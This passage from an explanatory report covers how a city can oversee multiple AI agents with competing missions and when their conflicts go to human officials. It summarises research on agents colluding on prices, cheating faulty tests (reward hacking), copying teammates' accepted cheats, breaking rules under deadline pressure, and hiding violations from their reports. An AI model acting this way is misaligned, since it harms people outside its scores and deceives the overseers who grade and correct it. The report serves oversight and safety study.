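The biggest difference is speed, since OIRA's 90-day review period would contain almost 130,000 one-minute signal decisions. An official can't review each one beforehand, so the operator has to choose between approving rules in advance, stopping certain actions until a person responds, and checking samples afterwards.

### Which conflicts go up

Four kinds of conflict should go to a person even if the agents have already agreed on a settlement:

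| Reason to escalate | Test | Example on the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | A plan would take away something a person is legally entitled to | A lane closure removes a disabled resident's only vehicle access |
| Irreversible harm | The operator couldn't undo the effect, or couldn't undo it in time | A diversion could delay ambulances during a major fire |
| Unclear law | Two readings of a rule lead to different actions, and no lawyer has chosen between them | The agents disagree on whether private ambulances may use a bus lane |
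| New value choice | The approved limits, ranking and weights don't settle the conflict | Nobody has decided what a point of clean air is worth, so P and Q both remain possible |

A disagreement about facts doesn't belong on this list if better data could settle it in time.

The operator shouldn't rely on the agents in a conflict to apply the tests. A program can block known cases, such as any command that closes a road to emergency vehicles. Any agent, staff member or resident should be able to escalate a case the program misses. If the program can't determine whether a case affects rights or could cause irreversible harm, it should refer the case to a person.

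Unclear law needs particular care because an agent can repeat a doubtful interpretation thousands of times before anyone notices, as happened in Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, Robodebt. The agents should all follow one confirmed interpretation, and the file should include any argument against it so that a lawyer can reconsider the interpretation.

### The file, the decision and the wait

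An official with a few minutes needs a short file. It should contain:

- the question, in one sentence, and the reason the agents couldn't settle it
- every option that passes the hard limits, plus the fallback, with scores and the source of each score
- each agent's best argument and its reply to the others
- the people the scores leave out
- the latest time at which a decision would still help, and what will happen if none comes

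For the corridor, the file could include a reminder that, under a simple sum, the choice between P and Q depends on whether a point of clean air is worth more than 1.2 points of the others. The official can then argue about that number instead of rereading three long cases. A separate program should assemble the file and shuffle the options, because an agent that wrote the file could put the plan it opposed where the official might overlook it.

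The right decision-maker depends on the question. A duty officer can handle an urgent traffic conflict, and a city lawyer can say which reading of a rule applies. A new choice between values should go to an elected official or someone acting under that official's written policy. The head of the transport department shouldn't decide alone between transport and clean air, for the same reason the transport agent shouldn't. Each decision-maker also needs a deputy, because conflicts will arise at night and during holidays.

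The deadline should depend on how quickly waiting causes harm. Officials might have two minutes to decide about a blocked ambulance route, one working day for a week-long diversion, and 60 days for the corridor plan. If the first official doesn't respond, the case should go to the official's deputy and then to the official's superior. The final decision on the corridor also needs a deadline, which section 7 of the US order doesn't provide.

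While they wait, the agents should stop changing the disputed setting and continue with everything else. The operator should choose a temporary setting in advance, preferably one that is safe and easy to reverse. Leaving things as they are isn't always safe. If a signal fault is blocking ambulances, for example, the duty officer's standing instructions should already tell the agents to clear the route. On the corridor, a long delay would hurt all three missions. The agents also mustn't use the time to improve their own fallbacks, just as they mustn't during negotiations.

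An agent that benefits from the temporary setting has a reason to stall, much as the Pentagon did. The operator can reduce this incentive by closing the file at a fixed time, even if some agents haven't replied. The reasons for the official's decision should go into a shared log so that a program can apply them to similar cases until a review date.

### Handling 400 conflicts with 20 decisions

Suppose the city's agents have 400 conflicts a day and its officials can decide 20 of them. The agents and their programs must settle the other 380. If one official spent an eight-hour day on the 20 cases, each case would get 24 minutes. Reviewing all 400 would leave 72 seconds for each, barely enough time to read the question.

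Even a fairly accurate screening program can overload the officials. Suppose 12 of the 400 conflicts need a person, and the program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would send the officials about 11 genuine cases and 19 false alarms a day. They would fall behind by about 10 cases a day, and only a little over a third of the cases they read would need a person. The program would also miss about one genuine case a day.

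The officials should also keep some time for checking conflicts that were settled without them. If they reserve four decisions a day for random checks, 16 remain for escalated cases. To stay within that limit and still catch 90% of the cases that matter, the program would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 1.3%. Stricter tests might achieve this, but they could also make the program miss more of those cases.

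Settling many conflicts with one decision is usually better than settling each separately. If 60 of the 400 are about buses and ambulances at similar junctions, an official can set one rule for all of them. The city will need more staff in the first few weeks because few such rules will exist. If officials still can't handle the caseload after that, the city should hire more people or give the agents less to do. Raising the threshold for irreversible harm would bring the caseload within capacity, but it would not make the decisions any safer.

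Random checks find common mistakes better than rare ones. If 2% of the 380 daily lower-level settlements are wrong, the agents make seven or eight bad settlements a day, but a daily sample of four will include one only about every 12 days. If officials find no mistakes in 100 checks, which would take 25 days, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%, which could still mean 11 bad settlements a day. They should therefore check more of the settlements that could do serious harm and fewer of the minor ones, such as a ten-second change to a green light.

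### How much authority to leave to AI

Politicians and AI companies disagree about how far people should hand decisions to AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI could reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and proposed an international "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight and independent checks.

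Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

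An agent with a public mission can make a small policy decision while appearing only to carry out a task, especially if its instructions leave the tradeoff open. For example, an agent that retimes a traffic signal may also be deciding that commuters should wait longer so that children breathe cleaner air.

The practical argument for giving agents more authority is that human review is slow and often poor. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. An official who approves 400 cases at 72 seconds each may contribute little to the decisions. During the review, patients wait for ambulances that a competent agent could have sent at once.

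Someone could accept all of this and still want people to keep more authority. If an official makes a bad choice, residents can demand reasons, complain to a court or vote for someone else. An agent's mistake may spread to every junction in the city before anyone sees it. Officials who stop making difficult decisions may also lose the knowledge they need to overrule an agent.

Much of the disagreement is about whether control means deciding each case or setting the rules. *Governing with agentic AI* describes systems in which a person sets the goal and boundaries but doesn't direct each step. That seems workable for the 380 routine conflicts, provided that officials can see the settlements, reverse them and change the rules. It works less well for new value choices, because nobody has set boundaries for them.

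If officials check how agents settled several hundred conflicts of one kind and almost never disagree with the results, the city can reasonably give the agents more freedom with that kind, and take it back if the results get worse. No such test can show how much extra journey time cleaner air is worth. An agent might predict what residents would choose, perhaps more accurately than a council member could, but residents would still need someone they could hold responsible for the choice.

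## How agents with different missions arrive at the same harmful shortcut

Formulas, bargaining and escalation all depend on disagreement between agents. But a shortcut can raise every agent's score while harming people whose welfare the scores don't measure. Since no agent objects, the arbiter approves it with little debate.

### A plan that nearly every rule would choose

Suppose someone proposes a fifth plan for the corridor, X, which sends lorries through a neighbouring district that has no sensors. Like a diversion through the side streets, it improves all three measures on the corridor. Residents of the other district are exposed to more exhaust, noise and danger, but no score includes these harms.

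| Plan | Transport | Clean air | Ambulances | Sum | Product of gains | Lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 100 | 35 | 60 | 195 | 10,500 | 35 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 60 | 190 | 36,000 | 60 |
| R | 62 | 62 | 62 | 186 | 32,768 | 62 |
| S | 40 | 45 | 95 | 180 | 9,750 | 40 |
| X | 90 | 80 | 96 | 266 | 198,000 | 80 |

X wins under all three formulas. It also wins if ambulances come first, scoring 96 to S's 95. No agent pays a pivot charge, because the arbiter would still choose X if it left any one of them out. The charge covers only the loss an agent causes to the other missions, so no agent is charged for the district's loss.

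The transport agent would still prefer P by 10 points. But X beats Q, R and S on every mission, and P would have the highest weighted sum only if a transport point counted more than 8.1 times as much as a point on the other missions. An official who read the agents' arguments would see a mild complaint about journey times but no mention of lorries in the next district.

Giving the district its own score would reveal the conflict but might not change the decision. X leads P by 71 points, so X would still have the higher total unless the district scored more than 71 points lower under X than under P. In a negotiation that needed everyone's consent, an agent for the district could refuse any plan that left residents worse off than no agreement.

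Agents could arrive at X by different routes, which call for different remedies:

| Route | Why the agents agree | What might change their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gap | None of their scores counts the harm | Measuring the district |
| Similar reasoning | Their models tend to make the same judgement | Using a model that makes different mistakes |
| Collusion | Each goes along because it expects the others to | Keeping the agents from seeing one another's choices |

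### A gap that all the scores share

The agents can arrive at X without any contact with each other. Three companies could build them on unrelated models, and each agent would still rank X first or second because, although their missions differ, the same city decided where to put the sensors.

When agents have separate missions, harm caused by one usually shows up as a loss for another. If a traffic agent speeds up traffic, for instance, a clean-air agent records more pollution. This exposes only harms that at least one mission measures. A plan that moves the harm to where no mission measures it looks like an improvement to every agent, and an agent that searches widely for good plans is likely to find some that do this. The agent doesn't have to intend any harm, and it may have no information about the people who live there.

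Training each agent to behave well may not prevent agents with different missions from taking the same harmful shortcut. In 2026 Anthropic tested teams of agents working towards a common goal, which it calls AI organizations, and found that their solutions were "less ethical yet more effective". Because those teams shared a goal, the result is only indirect evidence about agents with separate missions.

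### Models that reason alike

Agents can also converge because they run on the same model. In the August 2026 study in which three agents were told to rewrite one program in different languages, Anthropic also asked 30 agents to build a game together. They all started at the same time, and 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

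The same tendency did more damage when agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. Each agent's choice made some sense by itself, but it failed because all the others made it too.

An operator would notice the jammed queue because the agents missed their own targets, whereas with X they would all exceed them. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. Mission agents have different instructions, but those instructions may not affect a judgement that none of them mentions, such as whether a district without sensors matters.

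Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

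Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 5% of cases instead of 0.64%.

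The researchers convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges count as 1.41, and even a hundred would count as fewer than two. The formula measures how much information the votes contain about the average error rate, not the chance that a particular verdict is right. But voting also added little accuracy here. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, while the three judges averaged 92%.

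A majority vote can be less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the other models often outvoted it.

People's mistakes are also correlated, though apparently less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

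Some kinds of variety among models seem to reduce shared errors more than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, which shows whether the texts share patterns. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar. It barely differed when the pairs were sorted by how similar their answers were in meaning. The relationship is modest, and it doesn't prove that choosing models by text patterns would prevent shared failures. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, weaker open models shared few errors with the leading ones, and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5% on one set of questions. A panel of only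 GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%.

### How a group can overrule its members

Contact can make agents converge on a choice that few of them would have made alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents choosing between two opinions, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others thought and chose again. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed this formula:

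P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The group's current balance, m, is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The agent's tendency to follow the majority is β, and its own leaning towards the first opinion is h.

When β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only about 6% of the time. A large group that starts with this majority will tend to keep it, with about 96% holding the second opinion, even though each agent would slightly favour the first in an evenly divided group.

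De Marzo and colleagues found conditions for such traps in more than 60% of the opinion pairs they tested with one Google model, Gemma 3 27B. In one test, they added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The group switched opinion and kept the new one after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The agents had no missions and no memory of earlier rounds, so they had little information to base their choices on except the majority opinion. An agent that can see its own scores may be harder to sway.

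Group size also affects which option agents settle on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same word from two options. Repeated pairings could strengthen or reverse the agents' initial preference, or create one where they had none. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred the first word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. Above some size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

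Flint and colleagues caution that this kind of bias doesn't directly correspond to a conflict with human values. Their agents also earned points for matching each other's choices, which mission agents normally don't. The result is more relevant to a city with dozens of agents that need common conventions, such as which streets count as suitable for lorries.

A group can also overlook information that only one member has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If only the ambulance agent knew about a school on the lorry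 route, the other two might never take it into account.

Even weak pressure can lead agents to go along with a group. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents conformed to a stated norm in 80% to 88% of cases, and a casual remark from a few colleagues worked about as well as an executive's order. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports that a majority could prevail even when the moderator initially opposed it. Agents may also copy a cheat they have seen a colleague use.

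### Collusion with and without a private channel

Price-fixing shows how agents with opposed goals can cooperate at an outsider's expense. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and sold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Blocking messages is therefore not enough to prevent collusion if agents can see what the others do, as agents with missions on the same road usually can.

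Fear of retaliation seems to be part of the reason. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which the agents set significantly higher prices when the decision was rerun with worries about a price war inserted into their reasoning. Collusion can be fragile, because each seller could win customers by undercutting the rest. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that it is harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others, since an impatient seller cares less about later punishment.

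Plan X would be more stable than a price agreement. It is the best plan for both the clean-air and ambulance agents, so they have nothing to gain by abandoning it. Only the transport agent would prefer another plan. The agents don't need threats or promises to keep X in place, so differences in patience wouldn't make them abandon it.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested how long agents keep up a joint shortcut. Two agents checked each other's work and were allowed to accept it only after reading the partner's complete log. The log was always too long for their message channel, so the rule required them to reject everything, but accepting usually earned a reward. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted anyway. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded.

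Cahyono told 15 colluding pairs of agents from each of three models that the rewards had stopped. They still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. When a new agent without the reward replaced one partner, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining partner still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion, as did letting complete logs through, which made it possible to follow the rule.

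"Collusion" is a strong word for some of this behavior, since it began without an explicit agreement in 36 of the 45 pairs, and Cahyono calls the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule. Cahyono also selected pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, which may exaggerate how persistent collusion is. Still, the result suggests that agents that have used X for months might keep choosing similar plans after the city stops rewarding them for doing so, especially if they remember the earlier decisions.

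### How two departments kept an unlawful shortcut

Government departments can also converge on a harmful shortcut. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients based on averaged incomes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined the conduct of six people involved.

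The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy, and the tax office supplied each person's annual income. The scheme divided that income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The program would count $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they had truthfully reported earning nothing. If they couldn't disprove this, DHS would demand repayment.

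Averaging let DHS turn data it could already get into debts, and left recipients to find the evidence to disprove those debts. DSS's minister could take the expected savings to Cabinet as part of the budget. What the tax office gained is less clear. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner's dismay at how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

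In November 2014, before the scheme started, DSS received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the law journal LSJ. The law required the department to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight. A DSS lawyer later found no evidence that the department had shared this advice with DHS before the scheme began, according to SBS. DHS asked for legal advice three times in 2015, but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful.

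The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, knew that DSS considered averaging unlawful. Yet the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while the departments were preparing the proposal.

Later checks failed as well. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that in January 2017 a DHS lawyer told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS resumed it after a pause. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's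 investigation. The commission cleared the other four people, and did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The government did not stop relying solely on averaged income until November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process were unlawful. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

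Australia's Robodebt scheme involved deliberate deception, though agents can arrive at the same harmful shortcut without it. The scheme also began with a real disagreement between departments. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet, the documents no longer mentioned that disagreement, and nobody there represented the people who would receive the debts. An arbiter that sees only the agents' final positions could similarly miss an early objection.

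### Telling useful agreement from a shared mistake

Agents should often agree. The version of Q with clear lanes for ambulances was at least as good as the original for every mission, and it would be a mistake to reject it just because every agent supported it. Agreement can also be informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus between different models could identify sound reasoning better than models trained to grade it step by step, but it failed where the models shared a convention. In one chemistry problem, all four models gave the energy per mole when the answer required it per gram.

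Confidence doesn't distinguish the two situations. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult medical cases. Most chose the same wrong option on nine of 11 multiple-choice questions, and none expressed doubt about any case it went on to fail.

It helps to know whether the agents agreed before they saw one another's answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models conformed more when votes were public. If the agents support a shortcut in public but split when asked privately, social pressure probably explains some of the agreement. Private agreement rules out that explanation, but the agents could still have the same blind spot or rely on the same sensors.

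An operator can look for blind spots by testing the agents on old plans whose effects it already knows, including some that moved harm to a place nobody was measuring. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors that judges share. Someone has to mark the answers carefully, because the marking can change how many errors the agents appear to share. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), most of the six systems failed on 47% of the questions that at least one got wrong, but re-marking the same answers cut that to 14%.

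The best evidence comes from outside the agents' scores. The city can count lorries in the neighbouring district and put a temporary air sensor there to find out whether the corridor's lorries have moved onto its streets. If they have, X is a harmful shortcut, even if more agents with the same scores approve it. The same scores of 90, 80 and 96 could reflect a real improvement if the freight had moved to rail instead.

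## Whether agents report a shortcut or copy it

Suppose one of the mission agents works out that plan X sends lorries past homes in the neighbouring district. It can support X anyway, argue for another plan without mentioning the lorries, or flag the harmful shortcut, which means reporting it to the operator or to other agents instead of using it. Most of the evidence about flagging comes from coding tests, where the shortcut is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

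### A test that correct code fails

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) used the same kind of task. In one case, agents had to write a program that recognises leap years, and the faulty test wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year.

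Vaid's instructions forbade agents from changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task as specified was supposed to stop and explain why. It could fail the test honestly by submitting correct code, report the faulty test, or cheat, for instance by adding a line that gives the wrong answer only for 1900.

Agents working alone cheated about 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates submitted in the previous round. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Telling a city's mission agents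 that "the plan with the highest score wins" might have a similar effect.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because a team whose members had already cheated was probably working on a problem that made cheating easy. A later experiment avoided this by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record. The three models are all from OpenAI:

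| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One accepted cheat was enough to change most agents' behaviour. Vaid suggests two reasons. Agents may treat the acceptance as permission, and the record also gives them a method that works. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The method hadn't changed, so the approval must have mattered. Copying still occurred in a large majority of cases, which suggests that having a working method mattered too.

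Rejecting the cheat didn't stop the copying either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat then went to a different agent with the reviewer's decision attached, and 59 of those 172 agents cheated. If an operator catches a shortcut but leaves it in a shared file, other agents may still copy it. Nobody seems to have tested whether deleting it would help.

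The habit also carried over to new work. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had first seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Similarly, collusion in Cahyono's experiment ended when the agents lost their memories.

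For the largest test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

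An agent that turns down a shortcut without explaining why may even do some harm, because the others may learn only that the honest way fails. In a separate experiment, agents cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and never when the record was empty.

### When a warning helps

Vaid also had honest agents post warnings that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. Their effect depended on where they appeared and how many there were:

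| Warning | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| One message in the team chat | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 |
| A note in the work record | 81 of 84 | 78 of 84 |
| One chat message, with one cheater among six teammates | 61 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Two chat messages, with one cheater among six teammates | 61 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

A chat message in which the cheater recommended the cheat made no difference. The note in the record had almost no effect, but it was tested under harder conditions than the first chat message, because the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

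After a chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated when the record labeled it as accepted. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work. This is a sensible precaution, but the experiment changed the label, not the timing of the warning. A late warning might still work if the operator also withdrew the acceptance.

These results show the effect of a warning after an agent has given it. In a real group, only one agent may have noticed the problem, and the others have to believe that agent. In Anthropic's test of unshared facts, with 400 episodes per model, only groups running Mythos 5 usually chose the right option.

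A group can fail this test in two ways. The agent that holds the fact may not mention it, or may drop it once the others seem to agree. The others may also hear the fact but give it too little weight. If a lone objector to plan X spoke up 70% of the time and the others acted on what it said in half of those cases, the group would avoid the shortcut only 35% of the time.

Agents that are more willing to believe an objector are also easier to mislead. Anthropic also tested agents that had to rely on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that more trust would help when facts go unshared but hurt when a source lies. Mission agents have a reason to raise false alarms. The clean-air agent, for example, would gain 25 points if it persuaded the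 city that P had a hidden harm and Q won instead. So the other agents need evidence they can check, such as a lorry count.

### Differences between models

Vaid ran 14 of the 17 experiments on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

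It would be a mistake to conclude that Claude models don't copy. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they learned to cheat their grading program. They then gave other models some of the cheaters' passing programs as examples for a new task. The last column covers only cases where the model's first attempt failed and it tried again after seeing the test results:

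| Model | Copied, 3 examples | Copied, 10 examples | Cheated after failing, 10 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Here an earlier Claude model copied far more than GPT-5.5, the reverse of the order in Vaid's tests. The models are from different generations, and the cheats also differed. When the examples came from another source, whose cheats looked less like ordinary code, Opus 4.7 copied them only 15% to 19% of the time. A model may also copy little because it can't make the cheat work, though that seems unlikely for one as capable as GPT-5.5. The safest reading is that an operator has to test the exact models it uses and retest after an upgrade.

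Testing should include cases where the honest attempt has just failed. GPT-5.5 seemed almost immune to copying shortcuts until that happened. A mission agent is in much the same position when the city has just rejected its honest plan.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread through a series of agents that learn from each other's passing work. Each generation multiplies the share of cheats by roughly:

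R = k × θ ÷ u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it adopts the cheat when exactly one example contains it, and u is the chance that it passes when no example does. With five examples, a θ of 10% and a u of 40%, R is 1.25, so the share of cheats grows by a quarter each time. If u were 80%, R would be about 0.63 and the cheat would die out, because honest work would displace it from the examples. The cheat therefore spreads more easily when honest solutions are scarce. In some chains on hard tasks, it persisted after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the comments defending it became more persuasive as the chain went on.

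An arbiter can make the problem worse by favoring agents that cheat. When Hu and colleagues had models assign tasks to one of four coders, several models chose a cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same coder, presumably because the cheating coder's record of passes looked better. A city could make the same mistake if it gave more decisions to whichever mission agent had the best scores.

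### Fines, deadlines and other agents' luck

The agents in these tests could usually see the rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant to find out why agents break rules they have read. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the right certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without it charged $2,800. Across the basic conditions, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

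They compared three explanations from law and economics for why agents might obey a rule: they fear the penalty, they accept the rule's authority, or they learn what is normal from the rule and other people's behaviour. Each explanation fitted some models. Several nearly always obeyed a rule containing the word "requires", whatever the fine. Others weighed the fine against the savings. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, but only 34% of the time when it mentioned an unlikely fine of $2,400. The fine equalled the price difference, so with only a small chance of being caught, an agent could expect to save money by breaking the rule. An operator that announces a ten-point penalty for hiding a shortcut could get the same response from an agent that stands to gain 45 points.

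With a neutrally worded rule and weak enforcement, hearing that another company had been fined also raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. Hearing that another had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models. Vaid's audit line worked similarly, so it may help to tell all the agents when the city reverses a decision that one of them won with a shortcut.

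Deadline pressure was the hardest to resist. Under the same wording and weak enforcement, an urgent request cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. A strict instruction to obey the law regardless of what the user asked restored full compliance in only one of the twelve models. The ambulance agent will often face real deadlines, so an operator can't treat urgency as a rare test condition.

Some cheating may reflect confusion about which instruction comes first. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave lone agents tasks with one faulty test. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task counted only if every test passed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about similar dilemmas. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests,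 none of the agents cheated in 280 episodes. Two of the seven models had never cheated even without the sentence, so it could have made a difference in 200 of those episodes. The sentence hasn't been tested on agents that see a teammate's cheat accepted, though, and Vaid's agents copied cheats despite an explicit ban.

### Declining a shortcut without reporting it

Agents that see a problem often fail to mention it. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found that disclosure was least common among the six models that most often broke rules, whose reports operators most need. Those models disclosed the violation in 1 to 9 of about 20 final reports, while each of the other six did so in most of theirs.

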